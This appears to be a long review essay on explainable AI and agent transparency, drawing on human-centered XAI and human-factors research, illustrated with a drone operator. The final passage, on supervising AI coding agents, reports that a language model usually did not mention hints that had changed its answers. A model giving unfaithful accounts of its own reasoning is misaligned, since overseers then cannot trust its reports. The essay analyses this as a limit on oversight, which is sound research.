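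But some XAI researchers did know the relevant work, and knowing it did not always make them cautious about explanations or able to predict their effects. Ribeiro and colleagues cited the 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues as an argument for explanations, despite its finding about unwarranted trust. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cited earlier research on automated aids, including a 1999 study of people who agreed with an expert system's wrong advice. Before their first experiment, they still declined to predict whether seeing a formula would help people catch mistakes. They thought people who understood the model might correct it more or follow it more.

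Human-factors researchers had not settled the question either. The psychologists in DARPA's program had expected explanations to improve performance. Older experiments had found both misuse and disuse of automation, and someone worried about disuse could reasonably have concluded that people needed explanations to persuade them to use it. The studies that predicted over-reliance are easy to pick out in hindsight.

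The tasks also differed. Skitka's students had to do several things at once for more than an hour, and many of their errors came from events the monitor failed to announce. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, with nothing else to do, and the AI always gave an answer, so their experiment had no equivalent of an unannounced event. The comparison with Dzindolet's students is closer, because they also made one quick decision at a time. None of these experiments put trained operators in charge of a system for a whole shift, so neither literature offers much evidence about how explanations would affect someone supervising five drones.

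Human-factors research would more plausibly have changed what XAI researchers measured. In 1985, Woods proposed separating how well people judged advice from how much of it they accepted. If XAI researchers had done this, they could have detected over-reliance even without predicting it.

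## Human-centered explainable AI and its roots in human-computer interaction

While some researchers tested whether explanations improved decisions, others, mostly from human-computer interaction, asked how to choose which explanations to build. Their approach, human-centered XAI, starts with the people who need explanations and judges explanations by what they do for those people. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) described it as putting the human "at the center of technology design" and asked who that human is. For example, an engineer and a passenger need different explanations of the same self-driving car.

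Human-centered research in this sense finds out what people want to know before choosing what to build, so testing a finished algorithm on people isn't enough. Suppose a team invents a new kind of saliency map and tries it on 100 drone operators. The study can show whether the map helps, but the team chose to make a map before it had met any operators. A human-centered team would first find out what operators want to know when a drone turns. If they mostly want to know where it will be in five minutes, the team would not build a saliency map.

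Human-centered researchers also object to some common tests of explanations. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), a book chapter that Q. Vera Liao co-wrote, argues that people seek explanations to do something, so explanations should be judged by whether people understand enough to do it. Many researchers instead ask people to predict the model's output. The chapter cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues that found such tests can be misleading. For example, a doctor might learn to predict a program's recommendations but still be unable to tell when its reasoning is wrong.

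### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, proposed choosing explanation methods according to the questions users ask. (Miller here is Sarah Miller of IBM, not Tim Miller, who reviewed how people explain things.) They first listed the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and wrote typical questions that each kind would answer. They then interviewed 20 people who designed AI products at IBM, since designers often have to turn a research technique into something people can use. Each designer listed questions that users of a product might ask, then discussed which of the researchers' own questions, presented on cards, applied.

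The interviews produced 170 user questions. The researchers' nine categories covered 124 of them, and another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere. The remaining 24 included questions about how a system would change, what technical terms meant, and how other people had fared with the system.

Three of the nine categories concern the training data, the output and the system's performance, which developers can describe in documentation. The other six call for an explanation method, as the example of drone 3 shows:

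| Category | Operator's question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How do the drones generally decide when to land? | A short set of rules that approximates the whole model |
| Why | Why did drone 3 turn east? | The inputs that counted most, from LIME or SHAP |
| Why not | Why didn't it go to the western landing site? | The inputs that ruled out the western site |
| How to be that | What would have kept it searching? | The smallest change that would alter the decision |
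| How to still be this | At what other battery levels would it have turned? | A range within which the decision stays the same |
| What if | What if the headwind rises by 5 knots? | A chart of how the output varies with one input |

Identifying the question narrows the choice of method. One designer working on a sales inventory management tool was dissatisfied with LIME because it could show why an item was unlikely to sell (it was boot cut), but couldn't answer the "What if" question of whether a skinny cut would do better.

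The reason for asking matters too. Another designer said that people managing supplies need to know why a delivery will be late because the cause determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but they might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call.

In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) developed this into a procedure in which users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They also published a guide matching questions to techniques, which designers and engineers can use to discuss the options.

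The question bank has some weaknesses. The designers spoke for their users, all worked for one company, and may have been wrong about what would help. Several dismissed confidence scores, which one called a "stupid and hard to use metric". But according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, experiments have repeatedly found that showing how uncertain a prediction is works better than explaining the prediction at helping people rely on AI appropriately. Interviews are a good way to learn what people want to know, but finding out whether that information improves their decisions requires an experiment.

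Like DARPA's list of questions, the nine categories leave out the pilots' "What is it doing?" "What if" is the closest category to their "What will it do next?", but the operator would have to know which conditions to ask about. These gaps probably exist because Liao and colleagues started from algorithms that explain predictions, and most of the IBM products gave people recommendations or analyses. A team designing a display for drone operators could use the same procedure but would need to add the pilots' two questions.

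### Explanations for four reasoning errors

Human-centered researchers can also start from the mistakes people make. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, used research on medical decisions to match explanations to four common errors:

- *Representativeness bias* is judging that a patient has a disease because the case resembles it, without checking whether it resembles another disease more. The system can show typical patients for each diagnosis and how similar they are to this one.
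- *Availability bias* is overestimating how often memorable or unusual conditions occur. The system can show how common each diagnosis is.
- *Anchoring bias* is fixing on an early impression. The system can show the evidence for several diagnoses, and what would have to be different for its prediction to change.
- *Confirmation bias* is looking only for evidence that supports what one already believes. The system can show the patient's test results and vital signs before it shows its own diagnosis.

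The remedy for anchoring draws on the "premortem", an exercise in which people assume their decision has turned out badly and work out why. Gary Klein, who was on DARPA's psychology team, developed the premortem.

Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic tool for intensive care using a model trained on real patient records. Fourteen clinicians, averaging about three years' experience, each used it to diagnose one or two real cases while thinking aloud. Most avoided the AI's predictions at first because they did not want to be influenced, then consulted them later to look for alternatives. After seeing that the system was accurate on his first case, one clinician began with its predictions on the second and misdiagnosed it. Many participants wanted to check the original notes or heart tracings, even though the model had not used them. One found it contradictory that one blood pressure reading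 counted toward a heart attack and the other counted against it, so the researchers recommended grouping related measurements.

These observations can help improve a design, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations reduced the four errors or made diagnoses more accurate. They also had no comparison group that worked without the explanations.

Doctors can make all four errors without a computer. The list leaves out automation bias, which Skitka's group had studied 20 years earlier. Wang and colleagues do discuss people trusting an inaccurate system too much, and their advice to show the evidence before the AI's diagnosis might well reduce automation bias. But they drew this advice from research on diagnosis, not automation. They also recommended helping users form and test their own hypotheses, which is close to what Tim Miller later called "evaluative AI".

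### Questioning the field's assumptions

Ehsan and Riedl based their argument partly on their work with *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They had recorded 60 people explaining their moves aloud as they played, and trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these explanations. The network explained an AI agent's moves as if a human player were thinking aloud. People watched videos of the agent and judged how humanlike and understandable the explanations were, how well they justified the moves, and how much confidence they inspired.

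A second study compared two versions of the network, one that used only the part of the screen the agent took into account and one that used the whole screen. Where the situation allowed, participants preferred the more detailed explanations, which helped them form a stable mental model of the agent. But an explanation based on the whole screen might mention a truck that played no part in the agent's decision, so this mental model could be stable but wrong. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method sacrifices an accurate view of the agent's decisions for speed. They measured what people thought of the explanations but did not report whether people could predict the agent's next move or notice its mistakes.

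They proposed more broadly that XAI researchers examine their own assumptions. They borrowed the AI researcher Phil Agre's procedure of identifying a field's central assumptions, noticing what these leave out, making that central, and building technology around it. One assumption in XAI was that a good explanation persuades people to accept a system's output. As a counterexample, they described a hospital where AI decides the order in which radiologists read scans. A mistake could delay an emergency patient's treatment, so explanations that encourage reasonable skepticism might be safer. The researchers would have to work this out with the radiologists and others affected by the system.

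Ehsan and Riedl call this approach "sociotechnical" because it treats the technology, the people who use it and their organization as parts of one system. Their point about skepticism resembles Lee and See's 2004 argument that people can trust automation too much as well as too little. Ehsan and Riedl reached their point through critical theory and design research, without citing Lee and See.

### How colleagues used the advice

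In 2021, Ehsan and Riedl worked with Liao and two others at IBM on a specific sociotechnical design. *Expanding Explainability*, their paper, describes a salesperson at a cloud software company whose AI tool recommends a price for a bid. She finds its technical explanations convincing and submits the bid, but the client chooses a competitor. The tool's reasoning may have been sound for the factors it considered, but the client could have had a limited budget, or a pandemic could have changed the market, and other sellers might have known this.

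They proposed "social transparency", which shows what people did with the system's past recommendations, why they did it, who they were, and when it happened. A drone operator might learn from such a record that a colleague overrode drone 3 last week because its battery sensor reads low in cold weather, information that an explanation of the landing formula would not include.

To explore the idea, the researchers interviewed 29 people who used or worked on AI, with an imagined decision-support tool as the basis for discussion. They concluded from the interviews that social transparency could reveal three kinds of context:

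- The technological context includes how the AI has performed before, which could help people calibrate their trust.
- The decision context includes facts that matter to the case but are missing from the model.
- The organizational context includes how colleagues work and what the organization expects, which could help people act together.

The interviews suggest that people want this information and can imagine using it. They could not test whether it improves decisions, because the tool was imaginary and nobody's choices had consequences. A record of colleagues' decisions can also pass on their mistakes. Involving other people is not always a safeguard, since working in pairs had not helped Skitka's students.

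### The CHI workshops

Human-centered XAI researchers have held workshops at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, since 2021. The first two attracted more than 220 participants from over 18 countries and more than 110 submissions. The workshops also led to a special issue of a journal on interactive intelligent systems. Discussion in 2021 centered on going beyond algorithms. In 2022 it extended to "dark patterns", in which designers use explanations to manipulate people, for instance into relying too much on a system. In 2023 the organizers asked for practical remedies and ways to hold companies accountable.

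The 2024 workshop was about large language models, and the 2025 topics included benchmarks for these models, false explanations and audits. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) argues that it is increasingly unrealistic to expect users to look inside such models. It returns to social transparency as an alternative, since an organization can record who did what with a model, when and why, even if nobody there can inspect it. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a study of how conversational AI presents its sources, still cites the social transparency paper.

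AI agents that carry out long tasks are a harder test for this approach, because overseeing one is supervisory control. A record of colleagues' experience could help the supervisor decide what to delegate, but it would not show that the agent had strayed from its task ten minutes ago.

### What the reference lists contain

A simple check of how far human-centered XAI has reconnected the field with human factors is to look through the reference lists of three of its main papers for supervisory control, situation awareness and cognitive engineering:

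| Paper | References | On supervisory control or situation awareness | Closest to cognitive engineering or human factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 109 | 0 | Five by Klein or by Hoffman and colleagues |
| Liao and colleagues | 103 | 0 | One by Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman |
| Ehsan and Riedl | 41 | 0 | Two, on people's acceptance of robots and trust in them |

The 2022 chapter has no references on supervisory control or situation awareness either. The closest is Norman's general book on design.

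The six references by cognitive-engineering researchers in the first two rows show some contact between the fields, but five of them are about explanation and come from members of DARPA's psychology team. The sixth is Klein's premortem, which influenced what Wang and colleagues built. Ehsan and Riedl often use the phrase "human factors", but they mean qualities such as confidence and understandability, not the discipline.

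Reference lists are a rough guide, and researchers elsewhere in HCI did use human-factors theory. *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the proceedings of an Australian workshop, includes a system in which one person supervises more than a dozen unmanned vehicles. When new intelligence affects a vehicle's task, the system can explain the change with a narrated timeline and a map. Howe and Miller had warned in 2017 that researchers were building explanations for themselves. The same proceedings include an experiment by Vered, Howe, Miller and two colleagues that used Endsley's levels of situation awareness to organize what an agent told its operator. Participants who chose what to look at performed about as well as those who had to go through everything in a fixed order, and they had less workload and more trust in the agent, though the extra trust is an improvement only if the agent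 was trustworthy.

Some later papers also draw on both fields. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) cites the CHI workshops and a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (2024) cites Ehsan and Riedl alongside Clegg and Carayon, who had their own sociotechnical methods for designing work. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) cites several of Ehsan's papers and a paper on designing explanations with expert operators. But the three main papers connected XAI mostly with HCI, which had split from human factors in the 1980s, so they would not lead a reader to research on supervising automation.

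### Whether social context matters more than displays

Human-centered researchers can reply that most people who use AI are not operators. A loan officer or a salesperson can usually take time to ask questions without causing an accident. These users may care more about who is responsible for a mistake, what their colleagues do and whether the advice fits the rest of their work. One of the IBM designers said the uncertainty was often about how to use an output in other processes and tools. A display designed for a cockpit could be a poor model for such jobs.

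*Social explainability of AI* compares AI with air travel, where most passengers don't know how an aircraft works but trust the authorities that regulate it. The researchers therefore designed explanations of matters such as outside certification and data security. The comparison suits people affected by AI who do not operate it, such as patients. People who operate AI are more like pilots, who need working displays as well as good regulation. Regulators can certify a cockpit properly only if someone has studied how pilots use it.

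The defense is convincing for many office uses of AI, but it does not justify ignoring human factors, because that field also covers how organizations arrange work. In 2019 Clancey urged human-factors researchers to study this more.

A more serious criticism is that much human-centered work consists of interviews and imagined scenarios. Liao and colleagues interviewed designers, Wang and colleagues watched clinicians try a prototype, Ehsan and Riedl collected opinions about videos, and Ehsan and colleagues discussed a tool that did not exist. None of these studies tested whether explanations helped people do a job better. This is reasonable for early research, and Ehsan and Riedl argue that it would be risky to start with systems on which people's safety depends. Some of the same researchers also run experiments, including Liao, who worked on a 2020 experiment that compared how confidence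 scores and explanations affected accuracy and trust.

Social transparency would be fairly easy to test in the same way. Researchers could give one group of salespeople a working pricing tool and another group the same tool with notes from colleagues. If some of the notes were wrong, researchers could measure both whether people won more bids and whether they could tell good advice from bad.

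## Explanations designed from human-factors theory

The main papers of human-centered XAI offered little to people who supervise automation, but human-factors researchers were already working on explanations for them under the name of agent transparency. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) described what a display should show an operator about an intelligent agent, two years before DARPA briefed bidders on explainable AI. Most of the researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work, so the Defense Department was funding research on explaining agents to their operators before DARPA drew up its own program.

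### The three levels of agent transparency

Chen and colleagues called their proposal the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT. It sorts the information that a display can give into three levels:

- *Level 1* is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
- *Level 2* is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- *Level 3* is what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

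The levels of transparency correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. Endsley's levels build on one another, but a display can leave out a level of transparency. Someone with very little time may need only the agent's plan and the likely outcome, which are levels 1 and 3. LIME and saliency maps mainly provide level 2.

The model also drew on the belief-desire-intention framework from AI, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995. In this framework, an agent updates its beliefs about the world, chooses among its desires, and commits to some of them as intentions. A display can report the agent's goals and reasons, much as MYCIN could report its rules, but a deep network has no such list to report.

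Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to increase trust. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. They therefore looked at what operators do with an agent's suggestions, and distinguished five outcomes:

- The operator accepts a correct suggestion (a hit).
- The operator overrides a correct suggestion (a miss, or disuse).
- The operator accepts a wrong suggestion (a false alarm, or misuse).
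- The operator overrides a wrong suggestion and fixes the problem (a correct rejection).
- The operator overrides a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another mistake.

The last outcome can't occur in experiments with yes-or-no questions, because rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. But an operator who rightly distrusts drone 3's route can still replace it with one that hits a power line.

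Chen and colleagues expected that more information would mean more work for the operator, who has to read it all. They suggested having the computer calculate forecasts for her and showing some of the information as pictures. For example, the size of a vehicle's icon could show how soon the vehicle will reach its target.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas on people who acted as operators directing several kinds of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The first display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The third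 also showed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The agent's main recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants received messages containing such information and had to work out which mattered.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defense research agency, reports that participants accepted 87 percent of correct recommendations when the display showed the agent's reasoning. This was an increase of 11 percent over the basic display. When the display also included information about uncertainty, they accepted 89 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

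This figure alone can't show that the displays worked, since anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 100 percent. But Mercado and colleagues also measured how often people rejected wrong recommendations, and concluded that performance improved with transparency. Workload and response time did not increase.

Trust also increased, although the agent was wrong equally often with all three displays. This increase is an improvement only if people also became better at telling which recommendations to trust.

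The results are more encouraging than those of most XAI experiments, perhaps because of the kind of mistake the agent made. The agent left out information that the participants had, and they could spot the omission by reading a list of its reasons. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judging a review had the same text as the AI, so they had less knowledge of their own to check its reasons against. The two experiments are quite different, but comparing them suggests that operators gain most from an agent's reasons when they can check those reasons against information of their own.

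### When more information stops helping

Bhaskara found five studies that compared levels of transparency. In general, people did better when they could see the agent's reasoning, and their workload and response times did not change much. Beyond that, the results were inconsistent. In some studies, people did worse when they saw still more information. Uncertainty information raised ratings of usability in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but lowered them in another with a similar task.

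The studies are hard to compare because "high transparency" meant something different in each. It could mean a forecast of the outcome, a statement of uncertainty, or an extra detail about the agent's reasons. Only one of the five measured situation awareness, although three used a model named after it to design their displays.

In a series of experiments, people guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent recommended route changes. The agent might give dense fog as its reason, and in the fullest version it added that the report of fog was an hour old. This detail was accurate and possibly important, but the operator had to judge whether the fog was still there. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found in one experiment that the agent's reasons made people less complacent, but that adding the age of the information made them more complacent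 again. In another experiment, the reasons had little effect.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes in detail the study that measured situation awareness, which used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on four different displays and answering questions about it. They understood the robot's reasons and predicted its actions better when the display showed both the reasons and the predicted results than when it showed the reasons alone. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload was about the same with all four displays.

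The first of these results matters for XAI because researchers in that field often treat the reasons for a decision as the whole explanation. If drone 3's display shows only that a headwind is shortening its range, the operator has to work out why the headwind matters. A forecast that the drone will otherwise run out of power over the river makes this clearer.

The finding may not be robust, however. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested earlier displays for the same robot and found no difference in situation awareness. Trust rose in only one group.

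Human-factors researchers have tested transparency on professional operators, which XAI researchers have seldom done. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three studies of licensed crews in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret 16 traffic situations using four versions of the display for an automatic collision-avoidance system.

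The displays in these studies also depend on accurate information about the agent. That is easy to provide in an experiment such as *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, where the agent was simulated and researchers could decide its reasons. A designer who wants a level 2 display for a neural network has to get the reasons from a post-hoc method, and those reasons may be wrong. The designer can use the transparency model to work out what information an operator needs, but XAI researchers still have to find a way to obtain it.

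### Situation awareness as a guide to explanations

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, of MIT's aeronautics department, applied this model to XAI and in 2020 proposed their own three levels of explanation. Their 2022 paper, *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, added advice on workload and trust. They wanted developers to find out what users need to know about an AI system before choosing how to explain it.

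In SAFE-AI, level 1 explanations describe what a system did or decided, and the inputs it used. Level 2 explanations give the reasons, in terms of the system's model or goals. Level 3 explanations describe what it will do next, or what it would do if something were different. Chen and colleagues had focused mainly on displays for agents, whereas Sanneman and Shah wanted a framework for any AI system, including one that only labels images.

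The table applies both models to drone 3 as it turns east. The figures are invented.

| Level | On a transparency display | In a SAFE-AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What | Leaving search area for eastern landing site; battery 30% | The drone read its battery as 30% and decided to land |
| 2. Why | Western site is out of range because of the headwind | Battery level counted most towards landing, then the headwind |
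| 3. What next, or what if | Landing in 4 minutes; 95% chance of reaching the site | It will land in 4 minutes; it would have kept searching at 39% battery |

The SAFE-AI explanation and the transparency display are very similar at level 1. At level 2, the SAFE-AI explanation could come from LIME or SHAP, whereas the display describes a constraint that the operator can see on her map. Many explanations designed for one could also be used in the other.

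SAFE-AI puts forecasts and hypothetical cases together in level 3, so a developer could supply only a hypothetical case, call it a level 3 explanation, and leave "What will it do next?" unanswered. Knowing that the drone would have stayed at 39 percent helps the operator plan the next flight, but knowing that it will land in four minutes helps her reassign the other drones now.

Even from the complete table, she could not tell that the north end of the valley will go unsearched, because that depends on where the other drones are and which areas they have covered. Explanations of an AI system provide only part of situation awareness, as Sanneman and Shah recognize, and the rest has to come from other displays and the operator's own knowledge.

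They also suggested adapting the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to test explanations. Researchers would stop the simulation and ask the operator where drone 3 was going, why, and what it would do when it reached the landing site. Each question has a correct answer, so the test could reveal misunderstandings the operator did not know she had, as Sarter and Woods's pilots did not know they had theirs.

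### Trading detail for effort

An explanation can fail because it leaves out too much or because it takes too long to read. In an earlier experiment, researchers found a compromise by grouping related features by hand and describing an agent's goals with a few broad categories. People understood these descriptions fairly well without too much effort. Sanneman and colleagues then looked for a way to form such groups automatically.

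They worked with reward functions, which give the number of points an agent earns in each situation and so determine what it tries to do. Their method came from information theory:

$$\text{maximize } \; I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the full set of features, $Y$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the simplified version that people see. $I(Y;Z)$ is the number of bits $Z$ keeps about the reward. $I(X;Z)$ is the complexity of $Z$, measured as the number of bits it keeps about the features. Raising the constant $\beta$ increases the penalty for complexity, which produces broader groups.

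Suppose a drone earns 10 points for checking a rooftop, 9 for a stranded car, 2 for a field and 1 for open water, and comes across all four equally often. An explanation could list the four values or combine some of them into groups. The last column of the table shows how far off people would be, on average, if they guessed that each reward equaled its group's average.

| What the explanation says | Complexity | Average error |
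|---|---|---|
| Each of the four values | 2 bits | 0 |
| Roofs and cars are worth about 9.5; fields and water about 1.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Roofs and fields are worth about 6; cars and water about 5 | 1 bit | 4 |
| Everything is worth about 5.5 | 0 bits | 4 |

Grouping roofs with cars halves the complexity and loses little accuracy. Grouping roofs with fields is no simpler, and it is as inaccurate as giving everyone a single average. A good explanation therefore depends on which details it combines as well as how many it leaves out.

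Sanneman and colleagues tested whether an explanation's complexity and distortion are related to people's perceived workload and understanding. Participants saw explanations of reward functions in two settings, moving through a grid and collecting colored samples. In both, more complex explanations were associated with higher scores on the NASA Task Load Index, and explanations that distorted the rewards more were associated with poorer understanding of which features mattered. Distortion was also related to how well people understood what the agent would do, but only in the grid setting. The explanations in the sample-collection setting used more complicated pictures, and the researchers concluded that an explanation's visual design can undermine well-chosen content.

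This work addresses one possible cause of the separation between the fields, which is that human-factors theories were hard to turn into software. A developer can calculate complexity and distortion without running an experiment each time. Both are proxies, so someone still has to check that they predict workload and understanding in a given job. The experiments covered learning an agent's goals but not monitoring several agents at once.

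Workload also limits how many kinds of explanation a display can offer. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explainability, notes that explanations have mixed effects on trust. It cites studies in which people had a higher mental load or worked more slowly when they saw explanations, particularly several types at once.

### What passengers wanted to know

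Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), engineers at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, applied SAFE-AI's levels to automated cars in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*. They showed 340 licensed drivers six simulated driving scenes online. Level 1 explanations described what the car had detected, such as a pedestrian. Level 2 added what this meant and how it affected the car's behavior. Level 3 also described what would have happened if the car had not acted. Some participants read the explanations, others read and heard them, and a control group had none. After each scene, participants answered questions about what was in front of the car, why it mattered, and what might happen next.

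People who received level 2 explanations trusted the car most but also reported a higher mental workload. Level 3 explanations contained everything in level 2 and more, so the amount of information does not account for this. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that level 2 led people to actively interpret the scene. Level 3 may have done some of that interpretation for them, as Chen and colleagues had expected forecasts to do. People may have trusted the car less with level 3 explanations because these reminded them of a possible accident.

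People were more satisfied with text-only explanations at levels 1 and 2, but preferred text with a voice at level 3.

Nobody in this experiment had to drive, so it can't show whether the explanations would help someone take over from the car. An earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Avetisyan and colleagues describe, came closer to testing this. Drivers in a car that braked automatically drove most safely when it told them both what it was doing and why, although this also took the most mental effort. Those who heard only what it was doing drove worse, because they tried to take back control without understanding why the car had braked.

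The drone operator may therefore need more than level 1 information. If an alert tells her only that drone 3 is leaving its search area, she might send it back and leave it with too little battery to reach a landing site.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The designs described so far help a person decide whether to accept what a machine has done or recommended. Tim Miller questioned whether the machine should recommend anything. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* he compares two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against that idea. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

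He calls the approach of Prudence "evaluative AI". His argument runs as follows:

1. People make difficult decisions by thinking of possible answers and looking for evidence about them.
2. A recommendation interrupts this process by directing their attention to one answer before they have considered others.
3. Explanations usually make this worse, because they give reasons for the machine's answer and against the alternatives.
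4. A tool should therefore help people examine their own ideas, giving evidence on both sides of each.

A doctor using an ordinary explainable system has to work out why the AI made its diagnosis, whereas a doctor using evaluative AI works on the original question of what caused the patient's symptoms.

The theory behind the first step comes largely from Gary Klein and his colleagues' research on experts. In their account, an expert begins with a "frame", a rough idea of what is going on, and uses it to decide which data to look for. The data may then lead the expert to change the frame. Experts often use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then examine these one at a time. Good experts look for evidence against a possibility as well as for it.

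Miller therefore disagrees with researchers who want explanations to suppress intuition and force people to think slowly. He cites a 2003 study in which intuitive diagnosis of stomach and bowel disorders was more successful than deliberately testing hypotheses. This finding is a good reason to respect experts' intuition, but it less clearly justifies building a tool for testing hypotheses, unless the tool mainly helps when intuition fails.

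Suppose the drone operator suspects that drone 3's battery sensor is faulty. An evaluative tool could show her evidence for this (the reading fell by 12 points in a minute) and against it (the motors have slowed as they would with a weak battery). She could then ask for the same kind of evidence about the headwind. Miller proposes this approach for important, infrequent decisions that someone has time to think about. He does not recommend it for situations like hers, where she has four other drones to watch. She could instead use the tool after the flight to decide whether to ground the drone.

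The tool might still offer some guidance, because Miller allows it to narrow a long list of options to a manageable number. Someone who has not thought of the right answer would need this help. Without it, the tool might be evaluating only wrong answers.

Deciding what to do is harder when the AI is usually more accurate than the person. Withholding its recommendation prevents people from accepting bad advice, but it also deprives them of good advice. Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance without improving overall scores, which suggests that this loss is real. The small study of an evidence-based tool in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* didn't compare it with another tool, so it can't show whether such evidence leads to better decisions than a recommendation. The preferences of Miller's audience don't settle this either, since people also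 liked explanations that didn't make them more accurate.

### Measuring whether people understood

Meanwhile, DARPA's psychology team had turned its advice about testing explanations into a set of instruments. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and colleagues, begins with two seven-item questionnaires for different groups of respondents. Their items are almost identical and cover, for example, whether an explanation is detailed enough and whether it shows how accurate the system is.

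Researchers who did not build the system use the Explanation Goodness Checklist to evaluate an explanation by answering yes-or-no questions. People who have used the system fill out the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, rating their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. The checklist could catch an obviously poor explanation before anyone runs an experiment, and the satisfaction scale could show that users were dissatisfied with an explanation that experts approved of. Separating researchers' opinions from users' addresses the criticism that researchers were building explanations for themselves.

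A satisfied user may still be wrong, so Hoffman and colleagues also list 11 ways of finding out what people believe about a system. Here are three of them, applied to the drones:

- *Prediction.* The operator sees a new situation, predicts what a drone will do, rates her confidence, and explains her prediction. The explanation matters because she could guess correctly for the wrong reason.
- *Glitch detection.* She reads an account of how the drones decide when to land and looks for errors that the researchers have put there.
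- *Diagramming.* She draws the factors that affect a landing and how they are connected. This takes time, but could show that she has left out the wind.

Prediction and glitch detection are fairly quick. Recording people as they think aloud gives richer information, but the recordings take a long time to analyze. Researchers also have to watch for what psychologists call "knowledge shields", arguments people use to protect a mistaken idea from contrary evidence. The StarCraft players in DARPA's program may have been doing this when they rejected a correct explanation because they thought no human would fail that way.

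*Measures for explainable AI* also lists ten questions that can lead someone to want an explanation. One is the pilots' "What will it do next?", which the paper connects with how observable and predictable the system is. The closest to the pilots' "What is it doing?" is "What did it just do?", but that explanation would still come after the event.

The team's other instrument, the Self-Explanation Scorecard, ranks types of explanation, with highlighted features near the bottom and accounts of a system's failures at the top. A heat map over a rooftop would give drone 3 a low score. A record showing that the drone had turned back too early on three cold mornings, and that cold weather affects its battery sensor, would score much higher. Developers can use the scorecard to plan an explanation before they have a working system. They would still have to test the explanation, because Dzindolet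 and colleagues found that explaining an aid's mistakes could make people rely on it too much.

### Spacecraft, air traffic and software agents

Some recent experiments measure several of these effects together. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, compare types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator where the situation keeps changing. They measure performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and which explanations people prefer. With all five measures, researchers can see, for example, whether people prefer an explanation that distracts them from the rest of the task.

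*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* reports an experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI. They did worse when the cause was more uncertain, and fuller explanations were especially helpful in those cases. This fits the conclusion from DARPA's program that explanations help only when a task is hard enough for people to need them. The result also suggests that a display could keep explanations short in routine cases and expand them when the diagnosis is in doubt.

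Experience affects how operators judge such systems. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it. These were opinions, not measurements of performance, but the difference is a reason to be careful about testing a display on students if professionals will use it.

Transparency displays could also help people who supervise AI agents that write software. An engineer with five agents working on a program is in much the same position as the drone operator. Level 1 would show which files each agent was changing, level 2 would show its reasons, and level 3 would show its next steps and its prediction of whether the program would work afterwards.

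An agent built on a language model can write all three levels in plain English, but they are not equally trustworthy. Level 1 can come from a log of the agent's actions, and the engineer can check level 3 by waiting to see whether the forecast was correct. She has no comparable check on level 2 if it is the model's own account of its reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, usually did not mention hints that had changed its answers. A display that showed all three levels equally prominently could therefore lead her to trust the reasons more than she should.

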